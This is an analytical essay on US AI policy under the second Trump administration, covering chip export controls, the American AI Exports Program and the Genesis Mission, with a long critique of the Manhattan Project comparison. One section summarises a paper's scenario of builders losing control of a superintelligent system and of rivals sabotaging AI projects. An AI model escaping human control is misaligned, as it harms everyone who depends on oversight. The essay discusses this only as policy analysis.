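# The Trump Administration's AI Policy: Exporting the American AI Stack and the Genesis Mission

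## From the diffusion rule to the AI Action Plan, January to July 2025

Since January 2025, the second Trump administration has described artificial intelligence in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In export policy, it has treated AI as a product for general use, and federal officials help private companies sell American AI to much of the world. In science policy, it has compared AI to a nuclear weapons program, which a government pays for, directs and guards. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has likened government-led AI research to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic weapons, and in November 2025 Trump created the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program to speed up science with AI. The export policy came first, and it began with the diffusion rule, which the administration inherited and disliked.

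The administration wants to sell the American AI stack, meaning the layers of an AI system that companies can offer together, from chips and servers through data, models and security to applications. Chips are the easiest layer for a government to control, because only a few companies make the best ones and a large data center needs tens of thousands of them. The government does this through export controls, which require a seller to get an export license before shipping a listed item to a given country or user. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules. Its officials worry about diversion, where a legal buyer passes chips on to a forbidden one, and increasingly about remote access, where a forbidden user rents time on chips in someone else's data center.

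On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". In the AI industry, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses humans at nearly everything. But the federal term covers whatever the existing legal definition of AI covers, and older statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording, as the law firm Wiley (2026) explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Agencies still mix the two terms. When the Energy Department announced awards for "Super Intelligence for science", half of the 12 projects it listed included the term "AI", as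 Giella (2026) noted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

### The diffusion rule

On January 13, 2025, a week before Trump took office, the Biden administration released its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. Earlier chip controls, from October 2022 and October 2023, had aimed mainly at China, but the new rule required a license to send the most advanced AI chips to any country. Most of the remaining text, available online in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), set out who was exempt from the license requirement and how many chips everyone else could have.

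The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, had the easiest terms. Companies based there could receive chips without a license once they had signed a certificate promising not to pass the chips to outsiders, or rent them to outsiders for training the most powerful models, unless BIS agreed. BIS would by default refuse every application for countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and for Macau. The same policy applied to companies with a parent in one of these places, so a data center in Malaysia with a Chinese parent company counted as Chinese. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts about 120 countries between these two groups. India, Poland, Israel and the United Arab Emirates were among them.

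BIS set quotas for the middle group. Regulators rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Each country could accumulate 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027. BIS would apply a presumption of approval to applications within that limit and refuse any beyond it. The Biden White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the quota at about 50,000 advanced chips. That works out to 15,800 TPP per chip, about the rating of Nvidia's H100, then the standard chip for training large models. Small orders had a separate allowance of 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 chips at the same rating.

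| Buyer | Advanced chips allowed | Permission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company based and buying in the US or a partner country | No limit | None, after signing a certificate |
| Small buyer outside the embargoed countries | About 1,700 a year | None, after signing a certificate |
| Ordinary buyers in a middle-group country, taken together | About 50,000 through 2027 | License, with approval presumed up to the quota |
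| The same, where the government has made a security agreement with the US | Up to about 100,000 | As above |
| Approved "national" data center operator | Up to about 320,000 over two years | One approval per country |
| Approved "universal" operator based in the US or a partner country | Up to 7% of its own chips in any one other country | One approval for all countries |
| Buyer in, or owned from, an embargoed country | Almost none | License, with refusal presumed |

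The terms for "universal" operators mattered most to the large American cloud companies. These operators could build data centers almost anywhere with a single approval, but had to keep at least 75% of their advanced chips in the US and the partner countries, and American companies had to keep at least half in the US. A company such as Microsoft could serve Indian customers from data centers in India but could not move most of its computing there.

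BIS also controlled exports of model weights for the first time. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The rule covered closed (unpublished) weights of models that took 10^26 or more computing operations to train. Exporting these weights to any country required a license, which BIS would by default refuse for recipients based outside the US and the partner countries. American and partner-country companies could still run their own models in data centers abroad, except in embargoed countries, if they stored the weights securely. Open-weight models were exempt. Closed models less capable than the best open model were also exempt, even if they exceeded the computing threshold, so the effective threshold would rise as open models improved.

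BIS tried to close two ways around this control. It extended the control to weights that companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology, and it warned cloud companies that helping a customer from outside the partner group train such a model could make them accomplices in an illegal export.

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the rule was meant to keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries while American AI spread worldwide. Officials named chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance as the dangers. They also wanted to sell American AI abroad, and the Biden White House wrote that the world's AI should run on "American rails", a phrase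 that would also fit a Trump administration document. The two administrations disagreed more about the terms of sale than about whether to sell. The timing left Trump to decide whether to keep the rule, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy* pointed out at once that the rule would depend on the new administration's support.

### The announcement of May 2025

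Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. In documents dated May 12 and May 13, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was rescinding the rule. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) repeats the complaint that the requirements would have burdened companies and stifled innovation. BIS also objected that the rule would have damaged diplomatic relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Some of those countries were about to become large customers. Trump announced chip agreements with Gulf states that same week.

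The announcement was a press release, which cannot repeal a regulation. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS promised a regulation to formalize the rescission and, later, a replacement. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's client note *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*, BIS had not said when the replacement would come or what it would contain. The rule had formally taken effect on January 13, according to its Federal Register record (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), and in July 2026 that record still listed the rescission only as a planned regulation. The formal repeal came in November 2026, so for about 18 months exporters relied on an instruction to enforcement staff that Kessler or a successor could have withdrawn without writing a new rule. The older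 controls on China stayed in force throughout.

But BIS paired the announcement with three pieces of guidance that favored tighter controls. One concerned the Ascend AI chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. BIS at first took a very broad position on their use "anywhere in the world", according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The legal basis was General Prohibition 10, which forbids dealing in an item known to be involved in an export violation. Taken literally, BIS's position meant that a data center in Kuala Lumpur or São Paulo could break American law by using an Ascend chip. Within days BIS updated the release so that it only alerts industry to the "risks" of using advanced Chinese chips, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025).

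In the other two documents, BIS warned of the consequences of letting American chips train or run Chinese AI models, and advised companies on protecting their supply chains against diversion. The warning about Chinese models matters for remote access, since a Chinese developer can rent American chips abroad without importing any. Kessler summarized the policy as sharing American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries. The quotas on the middle group were gone in practice, while BIS's security case against China was, if anything, sharper than before.

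### The Action Plan and Executive Order 14320

In July 2025 the administration set out its own program in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which recommends nearly a hundred federal actions under three pillars: accelerating AI innovation, building American AI infrastructure, and leading in international AI diplomacy and security. Private companies do most of the work in all three, developing the models, building the data centers and finding the customers. The government's role is to remove regulations that hinder them, speed up permits for data centers and power supply, and adopt AI in its own agencies.

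The same division of labor applies abroad. The White House wanted the Commerce Department to gather proposals from groups of companies for full-stack export packages, which cover every layer of the stack. Federal lenders and the State Department would then help close deals that met American security requirements, according to the passage quoted in *Promoting the Stack*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

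Those passages present AI as a product to sell, but others present it as a matter of national security. The epigraph, from Trump, calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. In its diplomacy pillar, *America's AI Action Plan* pairs exports with stronger enforcement of chip controls and a promise to stop adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation. Sellers of ordinary products don't usually need to track them years after a sale, but the plan recommends exploring location verification features that would let officials check whether an advanced chip is still in the country it was sold to.

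The plan also assigns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to test frontier models for national security risks. The center is to work with developers to assess whether their models could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Biden's officials had cited similar dangers to justify the diffusion rule.

The plan also recommends investment in AI-enabled research and in large, high-quality scientific datasets, which companies have little reason to build and give away. When Trump launched the Genesis Mission four months later, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) listed this passage among the mission's forerunners. So the document that launched the export drive already contained part of the government-led science program.

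Trump turned the export recommendation into an order on July 23, 2025. Executive Order 14320, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), gave the secretary of commerce 90 days, until October 21, to set up an American AI Exports Program and issue a public call for proposals from industry-led consortia. The companies would have up to 90 days from the call to respond. Each proposal had to cover five layers:

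- computing hardware, together with storage, cloud services and networking
- data pipelines and labeling systems
- AI models and systems
- security measures for those models and systems
- applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming

A consortium also had to name its target countries, explain who would build, own and operate the data centers, and list the federal help it wanted. It had to describe how much of its hardware came from American factories, though Trump set no minimum share. The Commerce Department would choose among the proposals after consulting the departments of State, Defense and Energy and the White House science office. The chosen proposals, called priority AI export packages, would get priority access to federal loans and loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and money for feasibility studies.

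The order did not relax any export controls. Every proposal had to comply with the existing rules, so a consortium could win priority status and still need a license for its chips. The order also provided no new money, since the financing tools already existed and depend on what Congress appropriates. Trump added coordination and the government's endorsement, but their value to a company like Nvidia, which had no shortage of buyers in 2025, is debatable.

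### The argument for exporting

The case for exporting American AI assumes that foreign buyers will choose Chinese systems if they cannot get American ones, that their early choices will be hard to reverse, and that a large market share gives the United States lasting influence. The Action Plan relies most openly on the first assumption, warning that countries whose demand America fails to meet will turn to its rivals. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made the same argument against the diffusion rule in February 2025, saying its quotas would push middle-group countries toward China.

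But in 2025 China had few chips to sell them. Kessler himself told a House subcommittee that June that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, and that most or all would go to customers inside China. Under the diffusion rule, one approved operator in one middle-group country could have bought more American chips than that over two years. Kessler added that China was investing heavily and catching up quickly, so the shortage should not give Americans a false sense of security. That is a fair point about later years, but it is at least as good a reason to loosen the quotas as Chinese output grows as to drop them at once. The premise that China can supply other countries is much stronger for models, because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek let people download their weights for free, and supplying more copies doesn't depend on manufacturing capacity.

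The usual precedent for lock-in is 5G. Smith told a Senate committee in May 2025 that Huawei's success in mobile networks showed how hard it is to displace whoever arrives first. I doubt the comparison applies to the whole AI stack. Phone companies keep their radio equipment for many years, whereas AI chips age quickly and developers can often switch an application to another model with modest work. Customers can also combine layers from different countries. In January 2025, Microsoft itself began offering DeepSeek's R1 model on its cloud within days of the model's release, so customers could already run Chinese AI on an American company's servers.

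David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto adviser, answered such doubts with a Silicon Valley argument that the platform with the most developers tends to win, because each new developer makes it more useful to the next. This has been true of Nvidia's programming software, which many engineers know and few want to abandon. Full-stack packages are an attempt to extend this effect to the other layers. But foreign governments may not want to buy every layer from one country. The packages appeal to Washington because they are hard to leave, which is also a reason for a cautious buyer to decline them.

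Biden's and Trump's officials differed most on the claim about influence. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, welcomed the Action Plan in a statement released by the White House (2025) as a way to ensure that "the world continues to run on American technology". Biden's officials wanted that too, but their leverage came from limiting the supply of chips. A government that aligned its export controls and technology security with Washington's could double its chip quota. Without quotas, Washington can't offer that incentive, and a country that hosts a very large cluster of American chips gains some leverage of its own, because American companies then depend on its electricity and goodwill.

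The administration answered that it would sell to trusted partners and could check on them. Sacks argued in June 2025 that AI chips sit in two-ton server racks that an inspector can count, and that people were wrong to talk as if a smuggler could carry them off in a briefcase. This is a reasonable reply to concerns about diversion from large data centers, but it doesn't address remote access, because a customer in Shenzhen can use the racks over the network while they stay where they should be.

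## The Manhattan Project comparison and the Genesis Mission order, 2025

In 2025, while Sacks was defending chip sales, Wright was comparing the AI race with the Manhattan Project. Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI were already common soon after the Pentagon's research agency promised $2 billion for the field in 2018, according to Martin and Halina's essay on the limits of the comparison. One former program director at the agency thought it might take such a project to build a system as competent as a three-year-old.

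The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, proposed a more ambitious version in November 2024. All 12 commissioners approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), whose first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The report defined AGI as systems that match or beat people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. It recommended giving the executive branch the money and authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. Companies would therefore still do much of the work, with the government as their customer. The report also recommended that the defense secretary give the project a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill its orders before anyone else's. Congress had not acted on the idea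 when Wright took office in February 2025.

### Wright's statements

Wright first compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project on February 25, after visiting Los Alamos and Sandia, two laboratories that design nuclear weapons. He said in the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Emphasizes Importance of AI Leadership, Nuclear Modernization* (2025) that the country was again calling on its brilliant minds "to win the next race: AI". In a newspaper column the same day, he described the original project as a "frantic, secret, patriotic effort".

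Three days later, Wright was at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Army had enriched uranium for an atomic bomb during World War II. "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project," he said, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025). He was speaking at a joint event with OpenAI in which more than 1,000 scientists from nine national laboratories spent a day trying out frontier AI models.

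On April 3, the Department of Energy named 16 federal sites where companies might build data centers. In the announcement, *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025), Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the global race for AI dominance "the next Manhattan project". In July he posted on X that "The AI race is the second Manhattan project", as The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* reported. On July 24, one day after Trump signed the export order, Wright described the choice of four of the sites as a step to "accelerate the next Manhattan Project" in the department's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025).

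Wright used the phrase loosely, to cover scientists testing a company's products, a race between countries, and an offer of federal land to private developers. Oak Ridge, where the Army built a closed town in the 1940s, was one of the four sites. In 2025 the department was looking for companies willing to build there.

### The original project

The Manhattan Project ran from 1942 to 1946. President Roosevelt gave final approval for building an atomic bomb in December 1942, and the Army tested one in July 1945. Nobody knew which fuel would be easier to produce, so the Army built uranium plants at Oak Ridge and plutonium plants at Hanford, Washington, at the same time, while scientists at Los Alamos designed the weapons. The project cost $2.2 billion, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a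 study for Congress (Stine 2009). The first estimate had been about $148 million. In its peak year, the project accounted for 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP. The same share of GDP in 2025 would be roughly $120 billion a year.

Most of the people who worked on the Manhattan Project were not scientists. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) used a once-secret personnel report to find that employment peaked at 125,310 in mid-1944. Less than two years earlier, the project had existed mainly on paper. Los Alamos accounted for a couple of thousand employees at most. Turnover at the construction sites was so high that contractors made over 600,000 hires, and Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people had worked on the bomb by the end of the war. The historian Alexandra Levy explains in Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan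 Project?* that few of them knew what they were building. Congress knew little more. By Stine's account, its leaders gave the War Department close to a blank check in February 1944 without learning what it was for.

### What Trump ordered

Trump made the comparison official on November 24, 2025, when he called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" in Executive Order 14363 (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). His claim is narrower than Wright's, since a program can be urgent and ambitious without being secret, centralized or aimed at a weapon. The order's subject is also narrower. Trump opened with the race for dominance in AI, but his instructions concern the use of AI in scientific research, and he did not mention AGI.

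Trump made Wright responsible for carrying out the mission within the Energy Department. He gave general leadership to Kratsios, the science adviser, who coordinates the other agencies through the National Science and Technology Council. Wright then chose Darío Gil, his under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, to direct the mission. Wright must also coordinate with Sacks when setting up partnerships with outside companies.

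Wright's main task is to build the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system for the laboratories and approved outsiders. It has to bring together:

- the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud computing
- AI agents that explore designs, evaluate experiments and automate routine work
- predictive models, simulations and design software
- foundation models, meaning large models that users can adapt to many tasks, for each scientific field
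- federal, open and proprietary datasets, plus synthetic data from the department's own computers
- equipment for automated experiments and manufacturing

The equipment would set the platform apart from an ordinary computing center. An AI system that can order an experiment, read the result and choose the next one can test far more candidates than a person at a bench. *The Genesis Mission*, by Navin Girishankar and Chris Borges of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, cites a robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days, more than a typical doctoral student would run in four years.

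The order also set a chain of deadlines:

| Due | Days after signing | Task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 23, 2026 | 60 | Wright lists at least 20 scientific and technical challenges |
| February 22 | 90 | Wright identifies the computing, storage and networking available from government and industry |
| Within 30 days of receiving the list | Up to 90 | Kratsios reviews the list and expands it with other agencies |
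| March 24 | 120 | Wright picks the first datasets and models and plans how to add more securely |
| July 22 | 240 | Wright reviews the robotic laboratories and production facilities |
| August 21 | 270 | Wright seeks to demonstrate a first working version on at least one challenge |
| November 24 | 365 | Wright sends the president the first annual report |

The timetable is tight for a federal department, but at the end of it Wright had only to "seek to demonstrate" the platform, if funding was available. The challenges had to cover advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors.

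Wright must run the platform under federal rules on classification, supply chains and cybersecurity, and vet everyone who uses it. Outside collaborators must comply with export controls. This is one way the Genesis Mission could affect the export program, because a company that trains a model on the department's data may not be allowed to include that model in an export package.

Companies can take part through cooperative research agreements or by using the laboratories' facilities. They probably care most about who will own the results. Trump set no terms himself, but told Wright to write policies on the ownership, licensing and sale of inventions, including those from AI-directed experiments.

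The mission's best-known goal comes from a Department of Energy press release issued the same day as the order, not from the order itself. In *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), officials promised to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Four days later, in *Under Secretary Gil’s Letter to the Community*, Gil (2025) gave the national laboratories five years. Doubling in ten years takes growth of about 7% a year, and doubling in five takes about 15%. Neither the department nor Gil said how they would measure productivity or impact. Papers and patents are easy to count, but AI makes them easier to produce, so their number could double without any increase in discoveries.

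### How close is the likeness?

In his written *Testimony of the Honorable Dr. Darío Gil* (2025), Gil told the House science committee on December 10 that the department saw Genesis as this generation's "Manhattan or Apollo-scale" project. The Apollo comparison is easier to defend because Apollo was public and civilian. But both Apollo and the Manhattan Project had a single goal that anyone could check, which Genesis lacks.

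In 2009, Stine asked whether energy research could follow the model of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program, and she identified clarity of goals as a critical difference. The Manhattan Project aimed to build a bomb before Germany did, and Apollo aimed to answer Soviet successes in space with a moon landing, whereas energy programs pursued several goals that sometimes conflicted. Genesis looks much more like the energy programs. It has at least 20 challenges, and Wright revises the list every year, so it has no obvious end point. Stine also asked who would use the technology. The government was the customer for the bomb, so its price didn't have to attract private buyers, as the price of a new reactor or battery material must.

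Li Yan, who directs a technology institute at a Chinese state think tank, reached a similar conclusion in *America's Genesis Mission* (2025). Li argues that the Manhattan Project sought a single engineering breakthrough, while AI depends on constant changes to data, algorithms and computing, and calls the comparison "little more than a political rallying point". A Chinese analyst has reasons to argue that no country can monopolize AI, but the two projects' goals do differ.

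The comparison is more mixed on ownership. Zhang (2025), in *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, argues that the government owned the original project's land and controlled its patents, but has since declined from owner to "tenant", buying services from technology companies. This overstates the change. Contractors such as DuPont were essential in the 1940s too, and by Gil's testimony the Energy Department still operates the three most powerful publicly benchmarked supercomputers in the world. But companies own the best general AI models and have most of the money. In his letter, Gil put planned American investment in computing and data centers at more than $2 trillion over five years, or about $400 billion a year. As a share of the economy, that is more than three times the Manhattan Project's peak.

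Gil acknowledged the difference, writing that the Manhattan Project ran on "Federal government direction alone and in secrecy", while Genesis would need a partnership of unprecedented scope.

No one in the Genesis Mission has the authority that General Leslie Groves had as the Army's head of the Manhattan Project. Energy Secretary Chris Wright can direct his department's laboratories, but other agencies take part within their own missions and budgets. CSIS analysts point out that the administration is trying to coordinate a scattered research system without emergency powers or new money, and they warn that invoking the Manhattan Project cannot replace institutional reform.

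Some critics doubt that a president can launch such a program alone. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI?*, a legal commentary, notes that Congress passed several laws to authorize Apollo. The Manhattan Project offers little support for that objection, since Roosevelt started it in secret, though he did have wartime funding. Trump made six of his instructions "subject to available appropriations", which led Zhang to call the order an unfunded mandate. In December, Gil replied that Congress had already provided money to start the mission through that summer's tax and spending law.

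Unlike the Manhattan Project, Genesis is only partly secret. The department's planned AI work on the nuclear stockpile is classified. But McKenzie (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* that the administration announced Genesis with a public signing, and that the next day Gil and the physicist Kathryn Moler published an article in *Science* urging researchers to open the data, methods and code behind AI-assisted results to public scrutiny.

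Officials have tried hardest to reproduce the Manhattan Project's wartime urgency. Gil acknowledged in his letter that this urgency came from the threat of the war, offered competition with China as a substitute, and told staff to "act like our lives depend on our execution (because they do)". The short deadlines serve the same purpose. But the ten-year goal falls well after Trump's term ends, and a late demonstration would do far less harm than a German bomb would have.

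### The case against a crash program for superintelligence

The commission's proposal for a race to AGI drew a detailed rebuttal in March 2025 from Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical desert compound where the government has gathered chips and top researchers to build superintelligence and gain a lasting monopoly on power.

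*Superintelligence Strategy* objects to a Manhattan Project for AI on the grounds that China would not wait for it to succeed. If the project worked, China would be at America's mercy, and if its builders lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. China would therefore have reason to stop it in either case. Its agents could tamper with training data, its hackers could attack cooling systems or power plants, and in the extreme its military could strike the site, which satellites would easily find. Moving the data centers underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

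They still use the nuclear analogy, but they draw on deterrence and arms control rather than the race to build the first bomb. They compare AI chips to uranium, which governments track and keep from terrorists. They also reject a hands-off policy that lets companies sell chips to anyone who can pay.

One weakness of the argument is that it should also apply to private projects. By the paper's own account, corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects", and it is unclear why China would sabotage a federal data center but tolerate an equally capable private one. A declared government bid for dominance might provoke China more, but the danger to China would be much the same.

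The argument is a weak objection to Genesis as Trump ordered it, because a program for fusion and materials research does not threaten to give one country a monopoly on power. It is a stronger objection to Wright's language, because this kind of deterrence depends on what a rival believes a project is for. When a cabinet secretary keeps calling the AI race a Manhattan Project, it is harder for rivals to believe that Genesis is for scientific research.

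### Selling the bomb to allies

If AI resembles the atomic bomb, the export program is hard to explain, because governments do not sell the bomb to their allies. After the war, Congress ended nuclear cooperation even with Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described the underlying disagreement. People who expect dramatic increases in AI's power tend to want tight control of exports, a view that fits Wright's comparison. Those who favor wide sales, as the export order does, put more weight on the benefits of spreading American technology.

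Sacks rejected the comparison on The Hugh Hewitt Show, a radio program, calling the nuclear analogy "highly overstretched" because, he said, AI is primarily a consumer technology. The energy secretary and the White House's AI adviser were describing the same technology in opposite ways. The journalist Derek Thompson sees this as typical of the administration. In *Trump's AI Policy Is Indefensible*, he describes officials who each run their own fiefdom, with no shared theory of the economy.

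The administration's defenders can reply that the two policies concern different things. The Commerce Department wants to sell chips, cloud services and commercial models, while the Energy Department wants to do research with such tools and with federal data and laboratory instruments that are not for sale. A country can sell computers abroad and still keep its weapons designs secret. An analogy also doesn't have to hold in every respect. Private companies dominate AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on, but *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research (2025)*, a literature review, finds that writers use the comparison for several purposes that do not require the two technologies to be identical.

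Civilian nuclear exports are a better precedent for the export program than the bomb. From the mid-1950s, the United States supplied reactors and fuel to dozens of countries under agreements that limited their use, while keeping its weapons work secret. Selling chips under license is a similar arrangement, but it is harder to enforce. A country with a power reactor still needs other facilities to make a bomb, whereas a cluster of chips that serves a hospital can also train a dangerous model.

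The reply works better for Trump's order than for Wright's speeches. The order is about science, but "the global race for AI dominance" plainly includes the chips and models that the Commerce Department was trying to sell. The reply also works only for sales to friendly countries. Gil's letter called China "our most formidable competitor and adversary", and selling advanced chips to the rival in the race is inconsistent with any version of the Manhattan Project comparison.

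## The export program and new chip controls, October 2025 to November 2026

Trump's export order gave the Commerce Department until October 21, 2025 to set up the American AI Exports Program and invite proposals. The department's International Trade Administration (ITA), which promotes American exports, announced the program that day, as Abrams reported for the law firm Steptoe. ITA asked companies for comments on how the program should work but did not yet invite proposals. Comments were first due on November 28, but ITA extended the deadline on November 17 at industry's request, according to its *Press Releases*. The call for proposals opened on April 1, 2026, more than five months late, and closed on June 30.

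### What a consortium must offer

The program has two routes, described in the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team of companies that can supply the whole American AI stack and doesn't need a buyer when it applies. An "on-demand" consortium forms around one foreign deal and supplies only the layers the deal requires. The agency opened only the pre-set route in April.

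The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) gives the detailed terms. A consortium must cover all five layers listed in Trump's order, though a buyer can later choose only some of them. One "anchor member" leads the group and is responsible for it. The anchor must have its main office in the United States and no foreign parent, so IBM could lead a consortium but Samsung's American subsidiary could not.

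Foreign companies can join, on terms that depend on the layer:

- **Hardware:** ITA presumes that a package has enough American content if manufacturing in the United States accounts for at least 51% of the hardware's value.
- **Models:** Americans must own and control at least 51% of the company that owns the model. An American company can also supply a foreign open-weight model if it handles the deployment, fine-tuning, security and support.
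- **Data, security and applications:** Companies from most countries can supply these.

A package that falls short of the hardware figure can still win a place in the program, perhaps because factories in Taiwan make most of the best AI chips.

The firmest limit is that no member, subcontractor or local partner can come from a "country of concern". These countries are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, according to *An AI Exports Program Without a Map*, Consensus Drift's critique of the call. An American company could therefore build a package around a French open-weight model but not around a DeepSeek model. ITA also asks consortia to disclose any hardware from these countries, which suggests that it might accept some.

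In exceptional cases, the department can let a foreign company be the main supplier of the hardware or the models, but only in a package for that company's own country. ITA calls such a company a National Champion Enterprise. Consensus Drift gives the example of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, which could have this status in packages for the United Arab Emirates but not for Egypt or India.

### How the department chooses, and what the winners get

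The commerce secretary decides whether each package is in the "national interest", after consulting the other agencies named in Trump's order. The secretary considers whether the package meets the program's requirements, whether it advances the order's goals, what security risks it poses, and how well it protects the buyer's systems. ITA set no scoring formula and no limit on the number of winners, so any package that the secretary found to be in the national interest would be selected.

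A winning package goes on a "menu" that American officials show to foreign buyers. Officials may also introduce the companies behind it to foreign governments, lobby for them, prioritize their export license applications and refer them sooner to federal lenders. ITA promises each winner only "one or more" of these benefits, and only when officials think it serves the United States. BIS can still refuse a license, and the lenders apply their own standards. The department can also back a rival consortium, or a company outside the program, for the same contract.

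### The 33 packages

Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration (ITA)'s *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). ITA had intended to decide on each within 60 days of finding it complete, which implied decisions by about mid-September. The Commerce Department named 33 packages on November 16, or 42% of the number submitted. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) calls them the first group, so more may follow.

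Only 19 companies lead the 33 consortia, because several lead more than one. Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake are among the leaders, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). Salesforce, another leader, offers a package that runs on its existing cloud architecture and uses Informatica's software to manage data. The package's AI agents use models from Salesforce and other companies through Agentforce, a platform Salesforce already sells. A buyer could presumably have ordered most of this without the Commerce Department's help. Salesforce told Stan that its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries.

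The on-demand route opened for applications on November 30. It may suit smaller companies better, since a maker of medical software, for example, no longer needs to find partners for every other layer of the AI stack before applying.

No sale can yet be credited to the program. Selection brings government support, not a contract, as IANS pointed out, and by early December the winners had been listed for less than three weeks. The best candidate is a 250-megawatt data center in South Korea, planned by Reflection AI, an American developer, and Shinsegae, a Korean retail group. But the companies agreed on it before the call for proposals, so the program's license reviews and loan referrals can't have produced the deal. Korean newspapers called it a project of the program, though Consensus Drift notes that the US government did not explicitly do so.

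### Would the deals happen anyway?

In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, published by Just Security in June 2026, before the first deadline, Winter-Levy and Tawil use the Korean data center as a warning. They support the program's aim of winning markets before Chinese companies do, but object that officials may claim credit for sales that American companies would have made anyway. South Korea is a close ally whose companies already buy American technology, so it needed little persuading.

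Winter-Levy and Tawil trace the problem to the call for proposals. ITA named no priority countries and did not define the national interest, leaving companies to pick the markets and explain why they matter to the United States. Companies will naturally choose countries where they already expect to sell. Winter-Levy and Tawil wanted the Commerce Department to publish a list of large "swing" countries that might otherwise adopt Chinese systems, and to ask each applicant what obstacle was blocking its deal and how federal help would remove it.

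They also doubted that such countries want what the program offers. Many governments would like American technology without depending on Washington, and a federal label makes that dependence more visible. Dependence was a concern in France even without a federal label. France put its national health data on Microsoft's cloud, argued for years over whether the US government could access the data, and eventually moved to a French supplier.

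The department cites broader goals. In the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get American systems "deployed at scale around the world", and William Kimmitt, the under secretary who runs the agency, added American jobs and technical standards as goals. By those measures, a sale in Seoul counts as much as one in Nairobi. That answers the complaint about geography but not the one about credit for sales, because the program did not create jobs that depend on a sale the company would have made anyway.

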